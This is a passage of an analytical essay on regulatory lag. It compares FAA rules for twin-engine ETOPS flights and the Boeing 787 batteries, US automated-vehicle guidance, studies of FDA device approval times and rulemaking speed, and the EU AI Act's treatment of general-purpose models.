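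Boeing began asking the FAA to relax the limit in 1980. Lynn Helms, who headed the agency until January 1984, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine aircraft fly such routes. He said in 1983 that he was concerned less about engine reliability than about the demands on the remaining engine after one failed. It would have to power the electrical and hydraulic systems and the de-icing, possibly at altitudes where icing is worst. Boeing added a fourth electrical generator and better fire suppression in the cargo hold, and Helms reportedly changed his mind before he left office. McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, still objected to a "totally new risk", but unlike Boeing it had no long-range twin to sell.

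In June 1985 the FAA issued an advisory circular that let airlines apply to fly two-engine airplanes up to 120 minutes from an airport. These flights became known as ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes. A second circular raised the maximum to 180 minutes in December 1988. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes the conditions. The aircraft needed, among other things, at least three independent generators. Each combination of aircraft and engine also normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service, so that the FAA could study in-flight shutdowns and list corrections to prevent more. The airline needed a year's experience with that combination, then a year of 120-minute flights before it could go to 180.

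### How the shutdown rate set the diversion time

The FAA tied the permitted distance to how often engines stopped in flight. For 120 minutes the rate had to be about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and for 180 minutes 0.02. A rough calculation shows why a longer diversion requires a lower rate. Let r be the number of shutdowns per engine-hour and t the hours it takes to reach an airport on one engine. With two engines running, the chance that one stops in a given hour is about 2r, and the chance that the other then stops before landing is about rt. If the aircraft is always at the maximum distance from an airport, the expected number of double failures per flight hour is about

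2r²t.

For the piston engines of 1952, r is 1/4,000 and t is 1, which gives one double failure in 8 million flight hours. DeSantis reports the same figure, so it probably came from a calculation like this one rather than a count of accidents.

| Engines | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Longest diversion | Flight hours per double failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engines, 1952 | 0.25 | 60 minutes | 8 million |
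| Threshold for 120 minutes | 0.05 | 120 minutes | 100 million |
| Threshold for 180 minutes | 0.02 | 180 minutes | About 420 million |
| Rate achieved by 2007 | 0.01 | 180 minutes | About 1.7 billion |

Because the rate is squared, halving it allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk. If the FAA had settled for the risk it accepted from piston aircraft, twins with a rate of 0.05 could have flown 25 hours from an airport. Instead, the FAA wanted twins to be at least as safe as the three- and four-engine jets already crossing the oceans.

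The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently, which isn't always true. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 took off with half the fuel it needed because of a conversion error, lost both engines and glided to a former air base. A month later a United Airlines crew shut down both overheating engines of another 767 during descent and restarted them after falling about 4,900 feet. Boeing correctly argued that extra engines don't help when the tanks are empty, but the first accident also shows that a low shutdown rate doesn't protect against a mistake that stops every engine. The circular therefore included special procedures for maintenance on both engines, and the 2007 rule added a low-fuel warning.

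The FAA could also measure the shutdown rate. At 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, 250,000 engine-hours should produce twelve or thirteen shutdowns, enough for a usable estimate. A single small airline provides much weaker evidence. In the FAA's example, ten twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 and would put the airline above a limit of 0.01 for twelve months. The FAA judged an aircraft type by its worldwide fleet and said it would not withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high rate.

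### Why the circular worked

The circular had force because the 60-minute rule was still in place and allowed exceptions only with the FAA's authorisation. An airline could propose another way to show that its flights were safe, but it still had to show that they were. The FAA could also withdraw an approval later. Unlike the threats that Wu defends, this guidance offered firms something they badly wanted. On the first flight under the new approach, from Boston to Paris in February 1985, a Trans World Airlines 767 burned 7,000 pounds less fuel an hour than the three-engine jet that usually flew the route.

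Permission also came in stages, and the early flights revealed problems. Between May 1985 and December 1986, airlines made about 13,000 such flights and reported 25 incidents, six of them more than an hour from an airport. An FAA official admitted surprise at how often engines had trouble in the first six months. In three cases, maintenance errors had left an engine short of oil and the crew had to shut it down. With diversions limited to 120 minutes, airlines and manufacturers could correct such faults before flights went farther from an airport.

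The FAA also used the flexibility of guidance. In 1988 it dropped a provision that had allowed 15 per cent more than 120 minutes, then restored it by letter in 1994. Another letter in 2000 allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. The FAA maintained its guidance much better than the FDA maintained its software guidance, probably because airlines kept submitting applications.

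Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period the shutdown rate fell to 0.01 or lower, half the rate the FAA had thought the industry could achieve. The agency gives ETOPS much of the credit, which is plausible, though engines would surely have improved somewhat without it. DeSantis wrote in 2013 that no twin-engine ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the programme was meant to address, but this depends on his judgement about which crashes to exclude. In at least one close test, a United Airlines 777 flew for 177 minutes over the Pacific on one engine in 2003 and landed safely in Hawaii.

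In the 1990s the FAA decided that the programme had grown too large to run as a special authorisation. It asked an advisory committee for a draft rule in 2000, published the proposal in November 2003 and issued the final rule in January 2007, more than 21 years after the first circular. The delay did little harm for twin-engine aircraft because they already had to meet most of the rule's requirements.

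It mattered more for aircraft with three or four engines. No rule required their operators to carry enough fuel to reach an airport after losing cabin pressure, which forces a descent to low altitude, where jets burn more fuel. Boeing calculated that if this happened between about 7¼ and 12½ hours into a 16-hour flight, a modern four-engine aircraft with normal reserves could reach neither its departure airport nor its destination. Operators replied that 35 years of experience showed new rules were unnecessary, much as Chalmers had argued about lifeboats. The FAA exempted most cargo flights and dropped the ETOPS maintenance programme for these aircraft, but it kept the fuel requirement. Writing guidance for the new design class had exposed this gap in the rules for the old one, but the gap remained until the guidance became a rule.

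### The Boeing 787's batteries

The FAA had accepted tests and analysis in place of service experience for the Boeing 777. Boeing had to show, among other things, that the new model did not have the faults of earlier ones. This approach works well for parts with a service history. But the 787, also designed for long flights over oceans, had large lithium-ion batteries, and the rules on aircraft batteries did not cover all their hazards.

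Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that it planned to use the batteries on the 787, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and in October 2007 the FAA published nine special conditions for them. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) calls the batteries novel or unusual compared with the technology "envisioned in the airworthiness standards". The requirements were binding four years before the 787 entered service in October 2011, so by dates alone there was no regulatory lag.

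The first condition required cell temperatures and pressures to stay safe during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and during any failure of the charging or monitoring system that was not extremely remote. The second required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". It therefore covered thermal runaway, the failure that occurred, in which a cell generates heat faster than it can lose it. The other conditions covered matters such as escaping gas, corrosive fluids and overcharging.

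On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's Logan Airport. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), one of the battery's eight cells had short-circuited internally, and the heat spread to the rest. Nine days later another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 during a domestic flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Nobody was injured in either fire. Regulators grounded every 787, the first grounding of an airliner model since the DC-10 in 1979. AVweb's *NTSB Recommends Changes In Battery Certification* reports that the aircraft were cleared to fly in April, after the FAA approved a modified battery system.

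The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the problem was how Boeing and the FAA had interpreted the special conditions. According to the NTSB, both testified at a hearing in April 2013 that they had considered the second condition relevant only to failures in which a cell vented with smoke and fire. Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that an internal short circuit in a cell would make only that cell vent, without fire. A message on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, quotes the finding that the assessment neither explicitly discussed this assumption nor gave engineering reasons for it. The FAA did not notice the omission or recognize that certification needed a test for thermal runaway.

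Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In February 2013 Deborah Hersman, the NTSB's chairman, compared that estimate with the two serious failures that had occurred in fewer than 100,000 hours. The observed rate was at least 200 times the predicted one. If the prediction had been correct, the chance of two or more failures in 100,000 hours would have been about 1 in 20,000, so bad luck does not plausibly explain them.

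DeSantis argues that the FAA should apply principles like those of ETOPS to new technology such as these batteries. The fault rate supports his argument, because for a twin, 250,000 engine-hours is 125,000 hours of flight, in which a fault this frequent would have appeared two or three times. But the batteries would have needed a different kind of trial. ETOPS could use flights close to airports, whereas a battery fire is dangerous on any flight, so the hours would have had to come from cargo aircraft, ground rigs or some less critical use of the batteries.

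Boeing's modification added insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that vents smoke out of the aircraft, so that safety no longer depended on every cell working properly. The NTSB made 15 recommendations to the FAA, two to Boeing and one to the battery's manufacturer, and urged better guidance and training for engineers who assess new technology. In 2017 RTCA, which writes technical standards for American aviation, revised its standard for rechargeable lithium batteries. The standard now includes a test of whether a battery can contain a thermal runaway. For years after the fires, though, the FAA kept writing special conditions for individual aircraft instead of changing the general rule on batteries.

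### Automated cars in the United States

The FAA must approve an aircraft design before an airline can use it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has no such power over cars. It sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. If a vehicle does not comply or has a dangerous defect, the agency can investigate and order a recall. The standards don't test how well a car drives itself, so a car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can meet all of them regardless of how well its software drives.

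Federal guidance on automated cars began in September 2016, and the Department of Transportation has replaced or added to it several times. The latest version, a national strategy published on 3 September 2026, creates no binding obligations, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA is also preparing a successor to its voluntary 2017 guidance, to cover subjects such as remote operation, software updates and safety management. Nine years is a long time to leave guidance on software in place, but companies lost no permission by ignoring the 2017 text, so they had little reason to press for a better one.

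The main binding federal measure aimed at automated driving has been a June 2021 NHTSA order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The 2026 strategy keeps this requirement. The reports help investigators find faults, but they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate because the order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. By contrast, the FAA could set limits for engines because it had data on both shutdowns and engine-hours.

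Most of the current rulemaking removes old requirements. Many standards assume a human driver, and some cite old test procedures. The two standards on clearing the windshield refer to engineering documents from the mid-1960s. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project that checked how 81 standards apply to new designs such as automated vehicles. By September 2026 the agency had proposed or begun changes to eleven of them. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, for example, would no longer require cars without manual controls to display which gear they are in. Other proposals would exempt these cars from the standards on windshield wipers and defrosters. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* describes a lighting proposal that NHTSA added in late October, open for comment until 26 November. It would drop the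 requirement for a manual turn-signal control in cars without manual controls and let any car carry cyan lamps to show that a computer is driving.

Each of these changes is sensible on its own. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive, while keeping the required stopping distances. Stopping distance matters whoever is driving, and a pedal is just one way to meet the requirement. Outdated requirements also hindered new designs. Transport Topics (2026) reports that General Motors ended work on the Origin, a vehicle without some manual controls, in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty.

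A standard for the driving itself is much further away. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The entry in the federal regulatory agenda, published by OMB, the White House budget office, lists this work at the "prerule" stage and says there is "no uniform approach" to assessing such vehicles. NHTSA planned to publish an advance notice in October 2026 asking the public how to measure driving competence. It would then have to write a proposal, take comments on it and issue a final rule. For ETOPS, the last two steps took more than three years, even though the industry and the FAA largely agreed on the text.

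NHTSA could weaken its position if it removes the old requirements before it has a driving standard to replace them. A company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals has so far needed an exemption from the standards that assume them, and in 2026 the agency granted the first one for commercial robotaxis. The exemption process lets officials ask for evidence before the car is in use. Once the old requirements are gone, manufacturers will be able to certify such cars themselves, although NHTSA would keep its powers to investigate and recall. The FAA, by contrast, kept its outdated 60-minute rule for twin-engine aircraft and relaxed it only for airlines that proved their reliability.

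### Approval before use and self-certification

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has moved faster, adopting the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their test methods are credible, record data in the vehicle and monitor its performance after sale. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to fit cars without drivers.

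Countries adopted identical rules for self-driving cars under two treaties, which differ in whether members accept each other's approvals. Under the 1958 agreement, an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and the other member countries accept that approval. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The American vote in favour therefore did not introduce approval before sale in the United States. The 2026 strategy aims to have other countries recognise self-certification. The secretary of the UN working party expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027, although UN News reported that it would do so in roughly one month.

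The working party kept to its timetable. Its chairman had said in 2024 that the regulation would be ready by mid-2026, and its secretary said that rules in motoring are normally settled before a technology spreads, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. The rules did come first in most member countries, but not in the two largest markets, China and the United States, where companies were running about 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025.

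Approval before use gives an authority evidence while it can still refuse a design. It also gives manufacturers a reason to help write a workable test, because they can't sell without one. Its main weakness, as the 787 shows, is that the people who approve a design may share its makers' assumptions. Mutual recognition adds another weakness. The standard of "a competent human driver" describes a result, so someone has to decide what evidence shows that a car meets it, and if one country accepts weak evidence, the others may have to admit the car.

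Self-certification lets a new product reach customers without waiting for officials to understand it, which is a benefit when the product is safer than what it replaces, as automated cars may well turn out to be. The drawback is that disputes come after the product is in use. By late October 2026, Tesla's Cybercab was on American roads without a steering wheel or pedals and was under a safety investigation because of it, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*. An approval authority would have had to decide whether that design was acceptable before the car reached the road. American states fill some of the gap with their own laws, which differ.

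| | Twin-engine airliners | Boeing 787 batteries | Automated cars, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1974, Airbus A300 | October 2011 | October 2020, first driverless rides open to the public |
| Interim instrument | Advisory circular, June 1985 | Special conditions, October 2007 | Voluntary guidance, September 2016 |
| Timing of the instrument | 11 years after first use | 4 years before | 4 years before |
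| Effect on a firm that ignored it | No permission to fly the route | No approval for the aircraft | None |
| General binding rule | January 2007 | None from the special conditions, which bound one model | None on driving performance by late October 2026 |
| From interim instrument to general rule | 21 years 7 months | Not applicable | 10 years and continuing |

The intervals are a poor guide to safety. The ETOPS circular stood for almost 22 years before the FAA replaced it with a rule, longer than IMO's guidance on waves from ahead has so far gone without a binding test, but the circular controlled the hazard throughout. The 787's requirements arrived four years early and failed because nobody tested the assumption behind them. The row on what happened to a firm that ignored the instrument is a better guide, though it can't distinguish ETOPS from the 787, since both had binding force. Those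 two differed in that ETOPS relied on a measured failure rate, while the 787's approval relied on a predicted one.

These three cases are not a random sample because each, like the APL China accident, is well documented for a reason connected with its outcome. The NTSB held hearings on the 787's special conditions because the batteries burned. ETOPS attracted a historian, DeSantis, because it succeeded. DeSantis relied heavily on Boeing's papers and a book by an insider, so the resulting account probably treats the sceptics of the 1980s too harshly. Automated cars draw attention because companies and politicians are still fighting over them.

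The FAA has written special conditions for many other aircraft, but hardly anyone writes the history of one that worked. For a fairer test, a researcher could sample special conditions from a past decade of the Federal Register, the official journal where the agency publishes them, without knowing how any turned out. The researcher could then follow each one through the accident and defect records to see how often the condition missed the hazard.

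## What statistics and interviews show about delay and guidance

Some researchers have studied hundreds or thousands of products and rules, including many that never caused an accident or a lawsuit. The delays they found are far shorter than those for ships and aircraft. The first medical device of its type waits about seven months longer for approval than later ones, and one large American department finished most of its rules within two years of proposing them. But these figures measure only part of regulatory lag, often the easiest part.

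### The first device of its type

The FDA must approve a high-risk medical device, such as a coronary stent, before anyone can sell it. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared approval times for the first device of each type with those for later ones. The first took 7.2 months longer, or 34 per cent, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for a later one. According to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), the data covered 847 approvals from 1977 to 2007 in 249 product codes, the FDA's categories for types of device.

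The time officials need to understand a new technology explains little of the delay. An earlier version of the research, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which use electrical pulses to stop dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA approved the first in 1984 and more than two dozen afterwards. From 1997 it gave some of the later models new product codes because their design had changed, for instance from one electrode in the heart to two. Officials knew the technology well by then, yet the first model in each new code still took longer to approve. Once Stern had accounted for whether a device was the first in its code, whether its technology was really new did not help predict the wait.

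The uncertainty was mostly about evidence. Officials were unsure how to assess the results of different kinds of study, and firms were unsure which data to collect, according to *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Smith School of Business' summary of a talk by Stern. She also studied nine types of device for which the FDA had published formal guidelines on what applications should contain and how it would evaluate them. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months.

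This estimate probably overstates the effect of guidelines alone. It covers only nine device types, and the FDA chooses when to write each guideline. The agency can hardly write one before its staff have worked out how to judge the device, and by then reviews might have been getting faster anyway. Based on the figures, these nine types also took about 15 months before the guidelines, well below the 21 months for an average follower, so they may have been easier cases from the start.

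A quick approval can still be wrong, and explicit conditions did not prevent the mistake with the Boeing 787's batteries. Approval times can't show whether the FDA's guidelines helped it catch more faulty devices.

The sample is also limited to approvals, so it omits pioneers that the FDA turned down or whose makers ran out of money while waiting. If pioneers failed in these ways more often than followers did, going first was riskier than the 7.2 months suggest. Firms seem to have thought it risky. The conference abstract *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) reports that financially constrained firms were 25 to 52 per cent less common among pioneers than among followers.

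A 2010 study by Carpenter and colleagues, which Stern cites, found that the second new chemical drug in a market waited just over a week longer for approval than the first. The FDA had a long-established process for drugs and could largely reuse its methods for testing one drug on the next. General rules for testing devices are much harder to write because devices range from pacemakers to breast implants. A regulator may therefore handle new products well as long as its tests don't depend much on their design.

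The seven months are also short compared with the decades for ships because manufacturers could not sell a new device until the FDA was satisfied. Stern puts the cost of the delay at more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing the device to market, which gives a manufacturer good reason to help officials settle on a test. Owners of large container ships could keep sailing while IMO worked on its stability criteria, so the harm from the delay fell on crews and cargo owners.

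Manufacturers cause some of the delay. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* covers 27 devices that the FDA chose for priority review and approved between January 2006 and August 2013. Review took 21 months on average, including time the agency spent waiting for manufacturers to send more information. The median was 15 months, so a few slow cases raised the average considerably. The main clinical trials took longer, averaging three years and five months.

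*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that, until recently, the claim that slow certification discourages new devices in Europe relied on manufacturers' own accounts. It describes a 2026 economic model based on how patents work. A patent's term runs from the day of filing, so every month of certification shortens its useful life. In the model, up to three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 per cent. The mechanism is sound, but the size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions.

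### How long rules take

American legal scholars have argued since about 1990 that federal rulemaking has "ossified". They say that courts began in the 1970s to demand a detailed justification for every rule, while the White House and Congress added other requirements. Agencies, they argue, then took far longer to make rules, abandoned some and issued guidance in place of others.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against the rules that the Department of the Interior, whose work includes managing federal land and wildlife, proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. They measured the time from proposal to final rule with a method that medical researchers use to show what share of patients are still alive after a given period. Here a proposal "survives" until the department publishes the final rule.

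The method can handle patients who leave a study early, but the Yackees left out abandoned proposals because agencies often drop a proposal without announcing it, which left them without reliable dates. About 11 per cent of proposals before 1976 and 12 per cent afterwards never became rules. The last two columns of the table adjust for the omission by multiplying the Yackees' figures by the share of proposals that the department finished.

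| Time since proposal | Finished rules, 1950–75 | Finished rules, 1976–90 | All proposals, 1950–75 | All proposals, 1976–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 80% final | 40% final | 71% final | 35% final |
| 1 year | 90% | 65% | 80% | 57% |
| 2 years | At least 90% | 90% | At least 80% | 79% |

Rulemaking clearly slowed down, but whether it ossified depends on what counts as too slow. The Yackees took their test from the scholars they were criticising. They would call rulemaking ossified if most rules took more than two years or a significant number took five. Only seventeen rules, less than one per cent, took five years, and the department issued over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period.

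The extra time also produced longer rules and fuller responses to public comments. The average final rule from the National Park Service, one of the department's agencies, grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the Park Service could address public comments in one sentence, without saying whether it had received any. In 1986 it used nearly 6,000 words to answer comments on a rule about signs and structures in one Washington park.

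Broader studies have reached similar conclusions. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements may even speed rules up, although the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal gets older. An older study of 150 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found barely any link between White House review and how long the rules took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) uses survey answers from 1,460 leaders of state agencies, which suggest that the states issue plenty of rules, though these leaders may be inclined to think their own agencies productive.

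Richard Pierce, a law professor who has long defended the ossification thesis and says he isn't neutral, replied to the Interior study in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). He praises the data but rejects the conclusion. He first objects that the Yackees started measuring too late, because an agency may work on a rule for years before it publishes a proposal. He cites a study of ninety EPA rules by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, in which the stage before the proposal took about four years on average and the stage after it took about one and a half.

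Pierce then applies the same ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that most of its rules really took six to eight years. That conclusion goes too far, because the EPA study was about emission standards for toxic air pollutants, which need far more preparation than a rule about signs in a park.

Pierce's other main objection is stronger. It concerns the hundred or so rules each year with large economic effects. Agencies make thousands of rules a year, most of them routine, so an average over all rules hides how long the important ones take. He doesn't claim that the routine ones are slow. He says every study of rules with large economic effects has found a process lasting many years, but he concedes that most looked at only one or a few rules and that nobody had studied a large sample systematically. His claim was therefore plausible in 2012, but he lacked the data to prove it, and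 the Yackees' good data covered ordinary rules.

He also thinks the courts were slowing agencies down well before 1975, and would prefer to compare rules from before and after 1906, when Congress first combined mandatory procedures with court review. He gives the example of steamboats. A law of 1852 created a board that could make boiler rules without court review, and he says it had taken the necessary action against explosions within five years. But explosions were already common and deadly by 1852, so even if the board acted quickly, Congress had been slow to create it.

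### What the averages leave out

The rule on long flights by twin-engine aircraft shows how much depends on when the clock starts.

| Starting point | Time until the final ETOPS rule of January 2007 |
|---|---|
| FAA publishes its proposal, November 2003 | 3 years 2 months |
| FAA asks a committee for a draft rule, 2000 | 6 to 7 years |
| FAA issues its first ETOPS circular, June 1985 | 21 years 7 months |
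| First Airbus A300 delivered, 1974 | About 33 years |

The Yackees' method would record the first figure. By that measure the ETOPS rule was slow, since only 3 per cent of Interior's rules took 1,000 days or more. But the measure leaves out nearly all of the time the new aircraft flew without a permanent rule. It covers only the end of the last of the three intervals used earlier.

Some delays don't appear in such data. If an agency expects a fight in court, it may never propose a rule, and Yackee and Yackee say that they couldn't test for this. They cite Mashaw and Harfst's well-known history of NHTSA, which turned from making rules to ordering recalls after losing six of twelve court cases about its rules but only one about a recall. A count of finished rules would show NHTSA making fewer rules, and possibly faster ones, just as it was giving up on the difficult ones.

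An average delay that leaves out unfinished cases can be far too low. Suppose ten new design classes each need a rule. Five get one after three years, and the other five still have none after twenty. The average for finished rules is three years, but the average wait across all ten is 11.5 years and rising. IMO's criteria for parametric rolling would count as an unfinished case and be left out of the lower average.

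Averages also combine rules that vary widely in difficulty. After 1974 the Fish and Wildlife Service, another Interior agency, finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but fewer than 60 per cent of its rules on endangered species. It finished about 85 per cent of the endangered species rules within two years. The agency followed the same procedures for both, but Yackee and Yackee suggest that the endangered species rules were more political or needed more complex science. A rule for a new design class is likely to resemble these harder cases, because officials have to work out how to measure the hazard and manufacturers know they will have to pay for the rule.

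For a forecast, it would be more useful to know how long regulators spent on earlier rules that needed a new test for a new hazard, including unfinished ones. None of these studies was designed to measure this.

### Revision after adoption

A final rule can also become outdated, as the lifeboat table did. Blais and Wagner (2008), in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts*, argue that American agencies have little incentive or capacity to update pollution standards when science or technology advances. Revising a standard takes most of the work of making a new one and carries the same risk in court. The pressure on an agency also comes mainly from the companies that would pay for a stricter standard, because they are organised and the people who would benefit usually aren't. Blais and Wagner therefore expect most standards to stay as they are, and think a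 revision may be as likely to weaken a standard as to strengthen it.

This seems to conflict with another result from the ninety EPA rules. Pierce reports that the agency kept changing many of them for years after issuing the final rule. But it made those changes in response to petitions for reconsideration and court challenges. A rule can therefore change often because someone with a stake in it keeps asking, while the scientific or technical assumptions behind it stay the same. Airlines' applications similarly kept the ETOPS guidance up to date.

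A count of revisions, like the Deloitte figure that Thierer cites, can make agencies look more up to date than they are, because a rule amended ten times may still rest on an outdated test. To find out whether agencies keep up with new designs, a researcher would have to read the amendments and record what prompted each one.

### Why firms follow guidance

Guidance is much harder to track statistically than rules are. Yackee and Yackee looked for signs that the Interior Department had started using informal documents in place of rules. They found no general rise in the number of regulations the department published without asking for comments. The Fish and Wildlife Service put out more news releases in the late 1970s, but the number fell to historic lows in the 1980s. Yackee and Yackee call this test preliminary because agencies also steer firms through manuals, policy statements and speeches,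 and no single source lists them all.

Blais and Wagner say that guidance is less effective than a rule at changing behaviour and costs more to enforce, because it has no legal force. But the FDA's guidelines for nine types of device were apparently useful enough to manufacturers to shorten reviews by months.

The difference may lie in what the firm needs from the agency. A device manufacturer can't sell anything without the FDA's approval, and following the guideline is the least risky way to get it. A manufacturer that submitted other evidence would have to persuade officials that it was good enough, while a competitor that followed the guideline reached the market. The ETOPS circular had force because airlines also needed permission, whereas NHTSA's guidance on automated cars wasn't tied to any permission that companies needed. If so, the same document could be almost binding in one industry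 and nearly useless in another.

The FDA's device guidelines also differ from operational guidance because they describe the evidence a manufacturer should provide. They are closer to interim criteria, and they influence the product before anyone uses it. Their apparent success is therefore weak evidence that advice to ship captains works.

Liability can give firms another reason to be careful. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied what happened when the FDA eased its requirements for certain types of device. More firms entered the market and new technologies improved. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they fell for mature technologies and where firms faced a greater risk of being sued. Rogers takes this as a sign that standards and liability had partly replaced approval. These results are encouraging, but the FDA presumably eased the rules for devices it already understood.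 Regulators lack that experience with a new class of design, and a court can't easily judge whether a manufacturer took reasonable care against a hazard nobody had recognised.

### What officials told the auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed regulators about technologies such as drones, automated cars and medical devices that use AI. GAO's *Federal Regulation* (2024) focuses on the FDA, the FCC and the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA and NHTSA. GAO picked them because they had issued or planned the most rules and guidance mentioning emerging technologies, so it was unlikely to pick an agency that had neglected the subject. It also spoke to five industry groups, five outside experts and officials in the European Union, Britain and Japan.

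According to the auditors, officials need time to learn about a technology, and while they are learning, newer technologies appear and raise different questions. The duration figures can't capture this problem. GAO didn't measure how long any of this took, but it found some obstacles that an agency could remove without making a rule.

One problem was poor contact with industry. The FAA had set up a section to work with companies on drones, but companies could take part only by invitation, and the agency hadn't put any contact details online. The Department of Transportation had a council to sort out gaps in responsibility for new kinds of transport, but had not told the public about its progress. The foreign regulators generally did more to exchange information with companies and academics. But GAO had chosen those three governments because they already had a reputation for this work, so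 the comparison was likely to make them look good.

Agencies' lack of legal powers was a harder problem. The FCC's general authority to auction radio spectrum expired in March 2023, and Congress had not restored it when GAO reported in January 2024. FDA officials told GAO that updated powers would help them regulate medical devices that use AI. But the FDA had not clearly identified and documented the specific changes it needed, or told Congress about them, even though members were already considering AI legislation. GAO recommended that the FDA do so, and the agency agreed.

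## General-purpose AI models and the rules drafted before them

The European Union's AI Act was still a draft when general-purpose AI outgrew it, so legislators could change it before it bound anyone. In 2023 they agreed on separate duties for general-purpose models, and these began to apply on 2 August 2025. By then, developers had found that a model could do much better if it used more computation on each answer, but the Act identifies the most powerful models by the computation used to train them. California and New York have since passed laws that use the same measure.

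### A draft built on intended purposes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) set rules for specific uses of AI according to their risk, in four levels from unacceptable to minimal. A system's level depended largely on its intended purpose, the use for which its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) offered it. For example, software for ranking job applicants was high-risk, so its provider would have to test and document it before selling it. This method came from EU product safety law and suits products like lifts, whose makers know how customers will use them.

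*General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, describes general-purpose systems as having a wide range of possible uses, some of which their developers never intended. The same model can translate a menu, write software and rank job applicants. Under the draft AI Act, officials had no clear reason to treat a model as high-risk if its provider named no high-risk purpose. Counting every possible purpose would have made almost every such model high-risk, including those that people used only to translate menus. A company that turned another provider's model into a recruitment tool would also have to document a product whose training it knew little about.

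The Commission's drafters used the vocabulary of their time. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that definitions of AI in 2021 were still mostly about particular tasks. Researchers introduced the term "foundation model" that year, for a model that is trained on massive amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. But in June 2020, ten months before the proposal, OpenAI had already begun offering selected developers GPT-3, a model that could write many kinds of text.

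### From exclusion to separate duties

The Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate, took up the problem first and initially left these systems out. On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the talks, circulated a compromise text, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Under its new Article 52a, a general-purpose system had no intended purpose within the meaning of the Act, so selling or using one would not in itself trigger any requirements. This followed from the draft's definitions, but it exempted the companies that knew most about the models. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, criticised the approach in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. According to Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022), she noted that the text was aimed at whoever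 adapts or deploys a system for a high-risk purpose.

After taking over the chair, France reversed the decision in May 2022. Its text covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers some of the duties (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022). BSA, a software trade association, complained in September 2022 that the Czech version that followed would make all general-purpose AI comply with most of the Act, whatever the risk or use. In December the Council postponed the matter. According to *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022), a later implementing act would specify how the high-risk rules applied to these systems, after a detailed impact assessment.

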